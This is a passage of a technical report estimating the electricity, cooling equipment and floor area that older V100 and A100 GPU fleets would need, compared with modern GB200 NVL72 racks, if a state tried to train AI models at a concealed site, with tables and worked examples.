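The GPUs themselves also stay below their ratings. *Measuring the Carbon Intensity of AI in Cloud Instances* (2022) tracked 256 A100s training a model with 6.1 billion parameters. They used 13.8 MWh in eight days, an average of 280 watts each, or 70% of their 400-watt rating. Eight V100s training a much smaller model averaged about 130 watts each, less than half their rating. GPUs draw even less when they spend time waiting for users' requests. When Luccioni and colleagues ran the finished BLOOM model on a rented system of 16 A100s, the system drew between 78 and 171 watts per GPU.

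Supercomputer operators usually measure power during Linpack, the benchmark used to rank their machines, which keeps a machine busier than most training does. Selene, Nvidia's own A100 supercomputer, is commonly quoted as drawing 2.65 MW with 4,480 GPUs, or 590 watts per GPU. *Zhores* (Zacharov, Arslanov and colleagues, 2019) describes a smaller Russian machine with 104 V100s that drew 48.9 kW, or 470 watts per GPU. Its servers held four GPUs instead of a DGX-1's eight, so fewer chips shared each server's processors, memory and fans.

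| Chip and workload | Draw per GPU, including the rest of the server (W) | Rated draw per GPU in a DGX server (W) | Share of rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100, training GPT-3 | 330 | 440 | 75% |
| V100, Linpack on Zhores | 470 | 440 | 107% |
| A100, training BLOOM | 450 | 810 | 55% |
| A100, Linpack on Selene | 590 | 810 | 73% |
| Probably H100, Firmus's server | 870 | 1,280 | 68% |

If an NVL72 in use also draws about 70% of its estimated maximum, or 91 kW, it would do 2.0 trillion peak FLOP/s per watt. That is 5.2 times as much as the GPT-3 servers, and 2.9 and 3.7 times as much as the A100 machines Jean Zay and Selene. On this assumption, the V100's disadvantage is slightly larger than its ratings imply, while the A100's may be smaller. If the NVL72 instead drew nearly all of its rated power, as a busy rack might, all three ratios would fall by about a quarter.

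These comparisons also assume that old chips can work together in larger numbers without losing efficiency. Firmus ran its benchmark on one server and then on eight. The eight servers finished 5.4 times as fast but used 70% more energy in total, because each spent more of its time exchanging data. Large training runs lose less efficiency this way because they have more work to divide among their chips. Still, a V100 fleet needs 20 GPUs for each GB200 it replaces, and its slower links add to the loss.

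### Records for the GB200

Energy records for Blackwell chips are scarce. IEEE Spectrum's *Nvidia's Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark* reports that only Lenovo submitted a power measurement in the MLPerf round it describes. The article gives 6.11 gigajoules for adapting a language model on two Blackwell GPUs. That figure can't be right, because two GPUs would need weeks to use that much energy. If the unit should be megajoules, Lenovo's system used half as much energy as Firmus's server did on what was probably the same task.

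Speed results are more common than power measurements. Nvidia reports that 512 GPUs in GB200 NVL72 racks completed the MLPerf test based on Llama 3.1 405B in 121 minutes, compared with 269 minutes for 512 chips of the H100's generation. Each GPU was therefore 2.2 times as fast. An NVL72 has about 1.4 times the rated power per GPU of a DGX H100, so it did about 1.6 times as much work per watt of rated power. This is close to the 1.8 times expected from 16-bit ratings and well below the 2.8 times implied by Nvidia's earlier projection.

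New hardware also takes time to reach its full performance. In August 2025, Patel and Nishball wrote that nobody had yet completed a very large training run on the GB200 NVL72. They blamed immature software and unreliable copper connections between GPUs within a rack. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Blackwell GB300 Sets New AI Training Records* reports later Nvidia figures for training DeepSeek V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. GB200s trained it at 606 trillion FLOP/s per GPU, or 24% of their 16-bit peak. GB300s reached 1,648 trillion, nearly three times as much, although Nvidia gives the two racks the same 16-bit rating. Differences in software and number formats probably account for most of the improvement.

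At 606 trillion FLOP/s per GPU, an NVL72 running at its maximum rated power would do about 340 billion FLOP per joule, not counting cooling. That is less than the higher estimate for Meta's H100s, which trained a simpler type of model. The extra electricity that old chips need therefore depends on what a state wants to train, and in the first year or so after a new generation arrives, it can be much less than expected from the chips' ratings.

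### Summit and the A100 supercomputers

Supercomputers are also evidence of how much space old chips occupy. Summit, which opened at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee in 2018, is the largest well-documented V100 machine. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, list it with 27,648 V100s and a power requirement of 13 MW. At 125 trillion FLOP/s each, the chips have a combined peak of 3.46 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or about 3,500 H100e. (One footnote in the paper gives ten times that speed. It must be a misprint, because the same paper says that a machine with 2.0 × 10^20 FLOP/s was over 50 times as fast as Summit.)

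By commonly quoted figures, Summit had 256 compute racks on a floor of about 520 square meters, and each rack held 18 servers with six V100s per server. Water flowed through metal plates attached to the processors and GPUs, at about 15,000 liters a minute for the whole system, and heat exchangers in the rack doors removed most of the remaining heat.

About 19 NVL72 racks, or 20 with a small margin, would match Summit's peak. At 130 kW each, 19.2 racks would need 2.5 MW, or about 3 MW with a fifth added for cooling and losses. Summit needed 4.3 times as much, again near the rated gap of 4.8. Summit's racks took up about two square meters each, including aisles, and at the same spacing 20 NVL72 racks would fit in 40 square meters.

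However, the ratio of racks was 13, much lower than the 45 calculated by assuming four DGX-1s per rack. A Summit rack had a peak of 13.5 quadrillion FLOP/s, about a third more than a rack of four DGX A100s, even though Summit's chips were a generation older.

The difference comes from how the racks are cooled. A DGX-1 is three height units tall, so 14 would fit in a standard rack. They would hold 112 V100s, almost as many as a Summit rack, but could draw 49 kW. Most air-cooled rooms can't supply enough cold air for that, so operators leave much of each rack empty. Summit's builders could fill their racks because they used water cooling, and water absorbs far more heat than the same volume of air.

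The effect is clearer when comparing two machines that both use A100s. Selene consists of ordinary air-cooled DGX A100s, usually four to a rack. Perlmutter, which opened at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California in 2021, packs its A100s into large liquid-cooled cabinets. The rack and Linpack power figures below are the commonly quoted ones.

| | Summit | Selene | Perlmutter (first phase) | 20 NVL72 racks |
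|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 27,648 V100 | 4,480 A100 | 6,144 A100 | 1,440 GB200 |
| Peak (H100e) | 3,500 | 1,410 | 1,940 | 3,640 |
| Cooling | Water | Air | Liquid | Liquid |
| GPU racks | 256 | 140 | 12 | 20 |
| GPUs per rack | 108 | 32 | 512 | 72 |
| **Peak per rack (quadrillion FLOP/s)** | 13.5 | 10 | 160 | 180 |
| Power during Linpack | 10.1 MW | 2.6 MW | 2.6 MW | 2.6 MW (estimated maximum) |

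A Perlmutter cabinet holds 16 times as many A100s as a Selene rack and has almost as much computing power as an NVL72. But it covers about two square meters, roughly three times the NVL72's 0.64 square meters, so the NVL72 has 3.5 times as much compute per square meter of cabinet. The NVL72 has about 20 times as much per square meter as Selene, whose racks each cover around 0.7 square meters.

Floor space is therefore a poor indicator of chip age. A state with good engineers could house A100s in a much smaller building than rack ratios for ordinary servers suggest. But packaging hardly changes how much power the chips need. Perlmutter had about 1.4 times as much peak compute per watt drawn during Linpack as Selene, a small difference compared with its advantage in density. Chips from ordinary data centers also come in air-cooled servers, so to pack them densely a state would have to fit them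 with cold plates and build new racks and plumbing.

### The trend across supercomputers

Pilz and colleagues used reports from many such machines to measure how fast efficiency improved. They selected 57 systems that opened between 2019 and early 2025 and ranked among the world's ten fastest for AI at the time, then divided each one's peak 16-bit speed by the power its site required. Efficiency rose by a factor of 1.34 a year (90% confidence interval: 1.25 to 1.43). Almost all of the improvement came from newer chips, while better cooling and power distribution contributed less than 5% a year.

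Over the seven years between the V100 and the GB200, growth of 1.34 times a year would give a factor of 7.8. That is much closer to the rated server gap of 4.8 than the factor of 10.5 from Epoch AI's 40% a year, but it is still too high. Only the bottom of the confidence interval matches the rated gap.

Efficiency improved even less between the machines at either end of the period. Summit had 0.27 trillion FLOP/s per watt of site power. Colossus, the xAI supercomputer that led the list in March 2025 with 200,000 chips of the H100's generation, had 0.67 trillion. That is 2.5 times as much after a little over six years, while the trend predicts about six times.

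The mixture of data may be part of the reason. Pilz and colleagues used reported power where they could find it, and otherwise estimated it from the number and type of chips. Their 300 MW for Colossus is an estimate, equal to 1,500 watts per GPU. At the 1,040 watts per GPU that Firmus's measurement suggests, Colossus would be 3.6 times as efficient as Summit. The 1.34 figure comes partly from records of operating machines and partly from chip ratings, so it is weak evidence that those ratings are correct. For a particular old chip, a record such as Summit's is more reliable than the trend.

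### Running old chips more slowly

An operator can reduce a chip's power by lowering its clock speed, the number of cycles it completes each second. Power falls faster than speed because a slower chip can also run at a lower voltage. Zacharov and colleagues tested this on a V100 in Zhores, using 32-bit arithmetic. The chip was most efficient at 1 gigahertz, delivering 67.4 billion FLOP/s per watt, compared with 47.7 billion at 1.5 gigahertz.

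That is a 41% gain in efficiency. If speed falls in proportion to the clock, the chip loses a third of its speed and draws 53% less power. Nvidia claims a better result for its maximum efficiency mode, with up to 80% of the performance at half the power. The test used the V100's ordinary arithmetic circuits, not its tensor cores, so the best clock speed for training could differ.

Most of the gain disappears for a whole site. A DGX-1 allows about 140 watts per GPU for components other than the GPUs, and these may draw about the same power regardless of GPU load. The table applies the Zhores ratios to a fleet of 10,000 V100s, each rated at 300 watts.

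| | Full speed | 1 GHz, same total speed | 1 GHz, same chips | Full speed, a third of servers off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100s in use | 10,000 | 15,000 | 10,000 | 6,667 |
| GPU power | 3.0 MW | 2.1 MW | 1.4 MW | 2.0 MW |
| Power of other components | 1.4 MW | 2.1 MW | 1.4 MW | 0.9 MW |
| **IT power** | 4.4 MW | 4.2 MW | 2.8 MW | 2.9 MW |
| Time for a 100-day run | 100 days | 100 days | 150 days | 150 days |

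Keeping the same total speed takes 5,000 more chips and reduces IT power by only 4%. If the other components drew half their allowance, the saving would be about 14%. The extra servers might not need extra racks, because each server draws less power and an air-cooled rack could hold six instead of four.

A state could instead keep its 10,000 chips and run them at slower clocks, which would cut IT power by 36% but make the run take 50% longer. Switching off a third of the servers would have almost the same effect on power and run time. Slower clocks are therefore useful mainly to a state with efficient servers, or with so many spare chips that even a small saving in power is worth having.

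Milder power limits may slow training less, because a lower clock speed slows arithmetic but mostly doesn't lengthen the time spent waiting for memory or other chips. *Sustainable AI Training via Hardware-Software Co-Design* cites tests at a supercomputing center in which limiting GPUs to 90% of peak power reduced energy use by 12 to 15% and lengthened training by 3%. If the GPUs had been running at full power before, a 10% cut in power and 3% more time would have saved only about 7% of the energy, so the actual limit was probably lower than 90%. Even a 15% saving would reduce the V100's disadvantage only from 4.8 to about 4.1 times.

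## Cooling equipment and floor space for old and new servers

Nearly all the electricity a server draws turns into heat, so a site that uses four or five times as much power to run old chips must also remove four or five times as much heat. The cooling method affects how many servers fit in a rack, how much extra electricity the site uses and what equipment stands outside the building. V100s and A100s mostly come in air-cooled servers, while an NVL72 sends most of its heat into liquid.

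### From the chip to the outdoor air

In an air-cooled hall, fans draw cool air in at the front of each server and blow it out hot at the back. *NVIDIA DGX SuperPOD* (Coppit, Lin and colleagues, 2019) describes such a hall for 1,024 V100s. Air handlers at the ends of the rows push cool air under a raised floor. The air rises through perforated tiles into a sealed aisle between two rows of racks, passes through the servers and returns to the air handlers. The air handlers usually transfer the heat to chilled water, which carries it outdoors.

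The air entering a DGX A100 can be no warmer than 30°C, according to Houston's *DGX A100 SuperPOD*. Summer days are hotter than that in many places, so most air-cooled sites need refrigeration to move heat from the hall to the warmer air outside. Small sites use packaged air conditioners, and larger ones use chillers, which cool water instead of air.

| Outdoor equipment | How it removes heat | Typical use |
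|---|---|---|
| Packaged air conditioners | Refrigerant carries heat to an outdoor condenser with fans | Sites of about 0.1 MW |
| Air-cooled chillers | Refrigeration cools water, and fans blow the heat into the air | Sites of about 1 MW |
| Cooling towers with water-cooled chillers | Some of the water evaporates and takes the heat with it | Sites of about 10 MW |
| Dry coolers | Fans blow outdoor air over pipes of warm liquid, without refrigeration | Liquid-cooled sites |

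Koopmanschap and Barten write that cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. Old chips can therefore change the kind of cooling equipment worth buying, as well as the amount. A site that would draw 2 MW with modern chips could use air-cooled chillers. If old chips raised that to 10 MW, its builders would have good reason to choose towers, though they could still buy more air-cooled chillers and accept a higher electricity bill.

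In a liquid-cooled hall, coolant flows through metal plates attached to the chips. According to Nvidia, this loop carries the heat to a coolant distribution unit, where a heat exchanger transfers it to a second loop that serves the whole building. Because the coolant picks up heat directly from the chips, it can be much warmer than the air in an air-cooled hall. Nvidia's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* describes systems that use liquid at 45°C. That is hotter than the outdoor air almost everywhere, so dry coolers can cool the liquid for much of the year.

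Dry coolers also save water. Nvidia estimates that conventional cooling towers use about 2.6 million gallons (10 million liters) per megawatt each year. At that rate, a 5 MW site with towers would evaporate or drain about 50 million liters a year, and a state hiding the site would have to get that water without drawing attention.

Modern racks still need some air cooling. Lenovo lists 118 kW of liquid-cooled power and 18 kW of air-cooled power for the GB300 version of the NVL72. In an ordinary hall, a rack drawing 18 kW in total would be fairly full. Vertiv's *AI Reference Design #0019*, for a 1.2 MW hall of GB200 racks, uses air to remove 24% of the heat. Vertiv's *AI Reference Design #027* (2025), for GB300 racks at twice the power, has a similar split and includes chillers. A modern site may therefore have the same kinds of outdoor equipment as an old one, but less of it.

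In a cool climate, a state might run old servers without chillers by filtering outdoor air and blowing it straight through the hall. The difficulty is moving enough air. By Nvidia's planning figure, 10 MW of servers need at least 740 cubic meters of air per second. At a low speed of 2.5 meters per second, that would take about 300 square meters of intake openings and the same area for exhaust.

### Why air limits the power of a rack

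Nvidia's *Planning a Data Center Deployment*, a guide for halls of DGX H100s, sets a minimum airflow of 4.4 cubic meters a minute per kilowatt. Oracle's *Capacity Requirements* uses nearly the same figure. At that flow, air warms by about 11°C passing through the servers. The A100 generation needs slightly less airflow per kilowatt. According to Nvidia, a DGX A100 moves 24 cubic meters a minute with its fans at 80%, or 3.7 per kilowatt at its maximum rating.

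Air cooling takes 4.4 cubic meters of air a minute per kilowatt, so a 26 kW rack of four DGX A100s needs about 115 cubic meters a minute. The air would move at 1.5 meters a second if it were spread over the whole front of a standard rack. An NVL72 cooled only by air would need nearly 580 cubic meters a minute, moving at over 7 meters a second through a rack almost completely filled with electronics. Fan power rises roughly with the cube of the airflow, so pushing five times as much air through the same equipment takes about 125 times as much power.

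Water absorbs about 3,500 times as much heat per degree of warming as the same volume of air. A flow of about 170 liters of water a minute, warming by 10°C, would carry away the 118 kW that liquid removes from Lenovo's rack.

Fast-moving air from the floor tiles may also not properly cool equipment at the bottom of a rack, which is partly why Coppit and colleagues leave the lowest positions empty. Their air-cooled design fills 34 racks, each drawing up to 21 kW, and puts two DGX-2s in most of them. A DGX-2 is a larger V100 server with 16 chips and a maximum rating of 10 kW.

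They also describe a version with a water-cooled heat exchanger in the rear door of each rack that cools the air leaving the servers. Most racks can then hold three DGX-2s, and the same 1,024 chips fit in 24 racks. This version needs no changes to the servers, so it would suit a state with a stock of old ones. The door and its water add about 300 kg to each rack, and the hall needs pipes, pumps and leak detectors.

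Air cooling can support denser racks than these if the hall is built for them. Nvidia's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* for the DGX B300, an eight-GPU Blackwell server, describes a standard rack of four servers that draws about 56 kW, more than twice as much as a rack of four DGX A100s. For V100s, a white paper by Nvidia (2019) describes racks with up to nine DGX-1s plus storage and networking. The nine servers alone are rated at 31.5 kW. Old servers seldom reach the limit of air cooling, though they often exceed what an existing hall can supply.

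### Old servers in an ordinary hall

A typical data center rack draws 7 to 20 kW, according to TechSpot. Oracle plans for 15 kW in a standard rack and at least 17 kW in one with GPUs. When Nvidia launched the DGX A100, Data Center Frontier's *NVIDIA Unveils Beefed-Up AI Hardware for Data Centers* calculated that a rack of five would need 28 to 32.5 kW and warned that not every data center could support that.

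Operators who lack the cooling to fill their racks need more floor space for the same servers. Nvidia's guide shows 32 DGX H100s in 8 racks at 40.8 kW each, 16 racks at 20.4 kW or 32 racks at 10.2 kW, with the same total power each time. The table makes the same comparison for 72 DGX A100s and for 180 DGX-1s, the numbers needed to match the peak compute of one NVL72.

| Rack power limit | DGX A100s per rack | Racks of DGX A100s | DGX-1s per rack | Racks of DGX-1s |
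|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 kW | 1 | 72 | 2 | 90 |
| 15 kW | 2 | 36 | 4 | 45 |
| 26 kW | 4 | 18 | 7 | 26 |
| 32.5 kW | 5 | 15 | 9 | 20 |

Four DGX-1s draw 14 kW, so a hall with 15 kW racks can hold V100 servers at the density assumed for the 45-rack comparison. A100 servers fit less well, and at 7 kW per rack they need as much as four-fifths of the space that V100 servers need for the same total work, even though each does 2.5 times as much.

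Spreading servers over more floor space also requires longer cables. Nvidia limits the cables in its H100 design to 50 meters, which restricts how far apart the racks of one cluster can stand. A state that spread thousands of old servers through a large hall would have to divide them into groups or use a network designed for longer distances.

In return, the state could use existing buildings. In a 2024 survey by the Uptime Institute, which advises data center operators, 22% of respondents said they used some direct liquid cooling, and nearly half of those had it in only a few servers, according to slides published by Datacenter Forum. Most existing halls could therefore take old servers with little alteration, while an NVL72 would need new plumbing and a much larger power supply to each rack. For buildings without a suitable water supply, Supermicro sells equipment that transfers 180 or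 240 kW of heat from the liquid to the room air, but the building must then remove that heat from the air.

### Racks for networks and storage

Clusters also need racks for network switches, storage and management servers, which narrows the gap in rack count between old and new servers. Nvidia lists 50 racks for a cluster of 140 DGX A100 servers. At four servers to a rack, 35 racks hold the DGX A100s and the other 15 hold the rest. Vertiv's 1.2 MW hall has 8 NVL72 racks at 132 kW each and 10 other racks at 12 kW each.

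| Complete cluster | Peak (quadrillion FLOP/s) | Racks | Peak per rack | Racks needed relative to NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 V100s, air-cooled | 128 | 34 | 3.8 | 21 times |
| 1,024 V100s, rear-door coolers | 128 | 24 | 5.3 | 15 times |
| 1,120 A100s | 350 | 50 | 7 | 11 times |
| 576 GB200s in NVL72 racks | 1,440 | 18 | 80 | 1 |

Without the supporting racks, the ratios were 45 for V100s and 18 for A100s. Including those racks lowers both ratios because more than half the racks in the modern hall contain no GPUs. The V100 ratio also falls because the servers are packed slightly more densely. Two DGX-2s contain as many chips as four DGX-1s, and a rear-door cooler makes room for a third DGX-2. The lower ratios are better guides to the size of a hall, although the amount of storage varies with the cluster's work.

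### Power usage effectiveness

Cooling accounts for most of the difference between a site's IT power and its total power. The ratio of total power to IT power is called power usage effectiveness (PUE). Epoch AI's *Methodology* for estimating the size of AI data centers cites an Uptime Institute average PUE of 1.44 for sites of 30 MW or more. Google averaged 1.09 across its data centers in 2025. A site needs enough transformers and chillers for the hottest day of the year, so its peak PUE matters too. Epoch AI assumes a peak of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for other operators unless it has better information.

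None of these figures isolates the effect of liquid cooling, because the large cloud companies also have better buildings and more experience. Nvidia compared liquid and air cooling directly for A100s and estimated a PUE of 1.15 with liquid and 1.6 with air. This means liquid cooling would use 28% less electricity for the same IT power. Nvidia and the data center company Equinix each found a similar saving, roughly 30%, in tests. But Nvidia was promoting a liquid-cooled version of the A100 at the time, so 1.6 may describe a rather inefficient air-cooled site.

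For older air-cooled halls, a reasonable PUE range is 1.3 to 1.6, with 1.45 as a middle value. The upper end is Nvidia's estimate, the middle value is close to the Uptime average, and the lower end allows for good management or a cool climate. Some operators get below 1.3. For example, the data center where OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100s had a PUE of 1.10. A hidden site is less likely to get below 1.3, because concealing cooling equipment usually restricts the airflow around it.

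For new liquid-cooled halls, 1.1 to 1.3 seems reasonable, with 1.2 as a middle value. Google's average and Nvidia's estimate support the lower half. The upper half allows for the heat that still goes into air, about a quarter of the total, and for chillers in hot weather. Some halls will fall outside this range too. Patel and Nishball used 1.35 for a typical rented data center, whether it held H100s or GB200s.

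With the middle PUE values, the old site's higher overhead multiplies the gap in power use by 1.45 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.2. An A100 site would need 4.4 times as much power as an NVL72 site instead of 3.6, and a V100 site 5.9 times instead of 4.8. Across the two PUE ranges, the multiplier could be from 1.0 to 1.5. Server fans count as IT power, so PUE leaves out some of the power used for air cooling, but the servers' power ratings already include it.

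### Hall area and plant area

The racks stand in a hall, whose area grows with their number. Nvidia's *White Space Infrastructure* recommends racks 0.8 meters wide and 1.2 meters deep for DGX H100s. Suppose there are aisles 1.2 meters wide in front of and behind each row. Every aisle serves two rows, so each rack accounts for half of the aisle on either side:

0.8 × (1.2 + 0.6 + 0.6) = 1.9 square meters

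This is close to the two square meters per rack at Summit. Air handlers, electrical cabinets and walkways at the ends of the rows take up additional space, so 2.5 square meters per rack is a sensible allowance for a complete hall. An NVL72 is narrower than a recommended DGX rack, but it needs similar aisles, plus space for coolant distribution units, so the same allowance will do for a rough comparison.

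The rest of the site holds transformers, switchgear, batteries, backup generators and cooling equipment. The area this equipment needs grows with the site's power draw, regardless of the number of racks. Koopmanschap and Barten write that a site with a heat load of about 10 MW, enough for some 980 DGX H100s, fits in roughly 2,000 square meters. At four servers per rack and 2.5 square meters per rack, the server hall would take up about 600 square meters, leaving 1,400 for the equipment. With a PUE of 1.45, the site would draw 14.5 MW, so the equipment would need about 100 square meters per megawatt.

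This is a rough estimate, and the true figure could easily be half or double this. Large cooling towers take up little space for the heat they remove. Epoch AI describes a building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, with seven towers that can together remove about 210 MW of heat. Each tower has two fans 5.5 meters across, so the fans cover less than 2 square meters per megawatt. Air-cooled chillers take up much more room, but builders can put them on the roof. A state could also save space by leaving out backup generators, because a training run can resume from its last saved copy after a power cut.

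### How much larger the building must be

If an old site and a modern one need the same area per rack and the same plant area per megawatt, the area penalty is a weighted average:

area ratio = (hall share × rack ratio) + (plant share × power ratio)

The shares are fractions of the modern site's total area. If the rack ratio is larger than the power ratio, the area ratio must lie between the two.

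Vertiv's hall with eight NVL72 racks has about the same peak compute as 1,460 H100s. Matching it takes 576 DGX A100s, rated at 3.7 MW in total. In Nvidia's figures for an H100 cluster, servers produce about 90% of the heat. At the same share, the IT equipment in the 576-server cluster would draw about 4.2 MW. The table allows 2.5 square meters per rack and 100 square meters per megawatt of site power, with the number of supporting racks scaled from Nvidia's A100 cluster.

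| | NVL72 | A100, four servers per rack | A100, one server per rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racks, including support | 18 | 206 | 638 |
| IT power | 1.2 MW | 4.2 MW | 4.2 MW |
| PUE | 1.2 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| Site power | 1.4 MW | 6.0 MW | 6.0 MW |
| Hall area | 45 m² | 515 m² | 1,595 m² |
| Plant area | 144 m² | 603 m² | 603 m² |
| **Total area** | **189 m²** | **1,118 m²** | **2,198 m²** |
| Power ratio | 1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
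| Rack ratio | 1 | 11 | 35 |
| **Area ratio** | **1** | **5.9** | **11.6** |

With four servers per rack, the A100 site needs about six times the area of the modern one. This is much closer to the power ratio of 4.2 than to the rack ratio of 11, because plant, whose area scales with power, takes up three-quarters of the modern site. The area ratio would be 7.0 if the plant needed 50 square meters per megawatt, and 5.2 if it needed 200. Rack density matters more, since the same A100s in an ordinary hall with one server per rack need nearly 12 times the area of the modern site.

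Dense liquid-cooled cabinets like Perlmutter's would shrink the hall much more than the plant. Even if the hall took up no space, the 600 square meters of plant would make the A100 site about three times as large as the modern one. Liquid cooling might reduce the old site's PUE to 1.2, but its plant would still cover about 500 square meters.

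## A worked estimate of the power, space and money an older fleet needs

To match the compute of 10,000 H100s, a state would need a site drawing about 37 MW if it used A100s, or about 50 MW if it used V100s. A site with NVL72 racks would draw less than 9 MW. The extra electricity would cost roughly $23 million a year for the A100s and $33 million for the V100s, which is little compared with the price of new racks. Building a site that can power and cool so many old servers would cost much more, possibly as much as the new racks.

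Ten thousand H100e would provide roughly 30% more computing power than the estimated peak of the cluster that trained GPT-4. At 40% utilization, it could repeat the training of Llama 3.1 405B in about 110 days.

### Matching 10,000 H100s

10,000 H100s have a combined peak of 10,000 × 989 trillion = 9.89 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The calculation for A100s in DGX servers follows.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
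|---|---|---|
| Chips | 9.89 × 10^18 ÷ 312 trillion | 31,700 |
| Servers | 31,700 ÷ 8 | 3,963 |
| IT power | 3,963 × 6.5 kW | 25.8 MW |
| Site power | 25.8 MW × 1.45 | 37 MW |
| Racks | 3,963 ÷ 4 | 991 |

The same steps give the estimates for the other fleets. Nvidia states a maximum of 3.5 kW for the DGX-1. The 6.5 kW figure for the DGX A100 comes from a later Nvidia guide, and the 10.2 kW figure for the DGX H100 comes from its datasheet. The calculation uses the middle PUE value for each type of hall, 1.45 with air cooling and 1.2 with liquid cooling.

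| | V100 | A100 | H100 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 79,100 | 31,700 | 10,000 | 3,960 |
| Servers | 9,890 | 3,963 | 1,250 | 55 |
| Racks of servers | 2,473 | 991 | 313 | 55 |
| IT power | 34.6 MW | 25.8 MW | 12.8 MW | 7.2 MW |
| **Site power** | **50 MW** | **37 MW** | **18 MW** | **8.6 MW** |
| Site power relative to NVL72 | 5.9 | 4.4 | 2.2 | 1 |

Network switches and storage would add about a tenth to the IT power of each fleet. The totals leave them out because old servers usually draw less than their rated power, and the difference is more than enough to cover this equipment.

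The NVL72 figure is based on a rack power of 130 kW. Nvidia's guide to its own version of the rack gives about 120 kW, Supermicro gives an operating range of 125 to 135 kW, and ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* uses 145 kW. At these values, the 55 racks would draw 6.6 to 8.0 MW of IT power. SemiAnalysis' page on the NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 gives 1.87 kW per chip, including a share of the cooling. That comes to 7.4 MW for the fleet, somewhat less than the 8.6 MW in the table.

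Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 MW. Half of the H100 fleet in the table, also 5,000 chips, has an IT power of 6.4 MW, so their estimate roughly covers the servers but not the cooling. In an air-cooled hall with a PUE of 1.45, 5,000 H100s could draw 9.2 MW.

### Cooling load and floor area

Each site's cooling load is about equal to its IT power. Engineers often size chillers in tons of refrigeration, a unit equal to about 3.5 kW. Nvidia lists the heat output of a DGX-1 as 12,000 British thermal units per hour, which is exactly one ton. The V100 site would therefore need about 9,900 tons of cooling, the A100 site 7,300, the H100 site 3,600 and the NVL72 site 2,000. Liquid would carry about three-quarters of the NVL72 site's heat.

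At a PUE of 1.45, the A100 site would use 11.6 MW for cooling and electrical losses, more than the NVL72 site would draw in total.

Based on Nvidia's airflow figures, either old fleet would need about 1,600 cubic meters of air per second. The totals are similar because the V100 fleet has more servers but each needs much less air. If a state cooled either fleet with outdoor air moving at 2.5 meters per second, it would need about 640 square meters of intake openings and the same area for exhaust.

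The floor area is based on the earlier allowances of 2.5 square meters per rack and 100 square meters of plant per megawatt of site power. The table also includes racks for networks and storage. Their proportions come from Nvidia's A100 cluster for the three air-cooled fleets and from Vertiv's hall for the NVL72 fleet.

| | V100 | A100 | H100 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racks, including support | 3,530 | 1,420 | 450 | 124 |
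| Hall area | 8,830 m² | 3,540 m² | 1,120 m² | 310 m² |
| Plant area | 5,020 m² | 3,740 m² | 1,850 m² | 860 m² |
| **Total area** | **13,850 m²** | **7,280 m²** | **2,970 m²** | **1,170 m²** |
| Area relative to NVL72 | 12 | 6 | 2.5 | 1 |

The A100 site would cover about one football pitch, and the V100 site nearly two. The V100 figure is probably too high, because a DGX-1 has fewer network connections than a DGX A100 and should need fewer supporting racks.

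The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood notes that large operators leave gaps between NVL72 racks so that the parts not cooled by liquid get enough air. If each of the 55 racks needed an empty position beside it, the modern site would grow by about 140 square meters, and the A100 site would be 5.6 times its size instead of 6.2.

A state could also pack its old servers more tightly. Nvidia advertised five DGX A100s in a 32.5 kW rack, which would cut the number of server racks from 991 to 793. At the density of the Perlmutter supercomputer, 62 large liquid-cooled cabinets would hold all 31,700 A100s. The hall would then be very small, but the site would still need more than 3,000 square meters of plant.

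### Smaller and larger fleets

Power and area grow roughly in proportion to compute, so the other sizes are easy to calculate.

| Compute | Equipment | Chips | Racks of servers | Site power | Total area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100e | V100 | 7,900 | 250 | 5.0 MW | 1,400 m² |
| | A100 | 3,200 | 100 | 3.7 MW | 730 m² |
| | H100 | 1,000 | 32 | 1.8 MW | 300 m² |
| | NVL72 | 430 | 6 | 0.9 MW | 120 m² |
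| 100,000 H100e | V100 | 791,000 | 24,700 | 502 MW | 139,000 m² |
| | A100 | 317,000 | 9,900 | 373 MW | 73,000 m² |
| | H100 | 100,000 | 3,130 | 185 MW | 30,000 m² |
| | NVL72 | 39,600 | 550 | 86 MW | 12,000 m² |

Small sites tend to have less efficient cooling than large ones, so the penalty at 1,000 H100e may be slightly larger than the table shows if the state puts its old servers in an ordinary office or factory building.

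At 100,000 H100e, old chips are hardly a realistic option. The A100 site would draw more power than Colossus, which Pilz and colleagues estimated at 300 MW, and have half the compute. The state would also struggle to find the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million advanced AI chips worldwide to stay untraced, and this fleet would need 317,000 A100s or 791,000 V100s.

A state might instead divide a fleet among several sites. Scher and Thiergart consider a training run spread over 20 data centers with 5,000 H100s each, and suggest that a state could well accept a cost increase of, say, 30% to do this. If dividing a 10,000 H100e fleet among ten sites also required 30% more chips, each site would draw 4.9 MW with A100s, 6.5 MW with V100s or 1.1 MW with NVL72 racks. Each of Scher and Thiergart's data centers would draw about 19 MW if the state used enough A100s to match the 5,000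 H100s, before adding the 30%.

### What fits in 10 megawatts

A state that already has a building may have a fixed power supply and want to know how much compute it can run there. For a 10 MW site with A100s:

10 MW ÷ 1.45 ÷ 6.5 kW = 1,061 servers, or about 2,700 H100e

| | V100 | A100 | H100 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racks of servers | 493 | 265 | 169 | 64 |
| **Compute at 10 MW (H100e)** | **2,000** | **2,700** | **5,400** | **11,700** |
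| Time to do 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilization | 147 days | 109 days | 54 days | 25 days |

The V100 site has a sixth of the NVL72 site's compute, but five months may be an acceptable wait for a state that expects to remain undetected. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues prohibits runs of 10^24 FLOP, a tenth as much, which a 1 MW V100 site could complete in five months. At 20% utilization, as in the training of GPT-3, the run would take ten months.

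### The electricity bill

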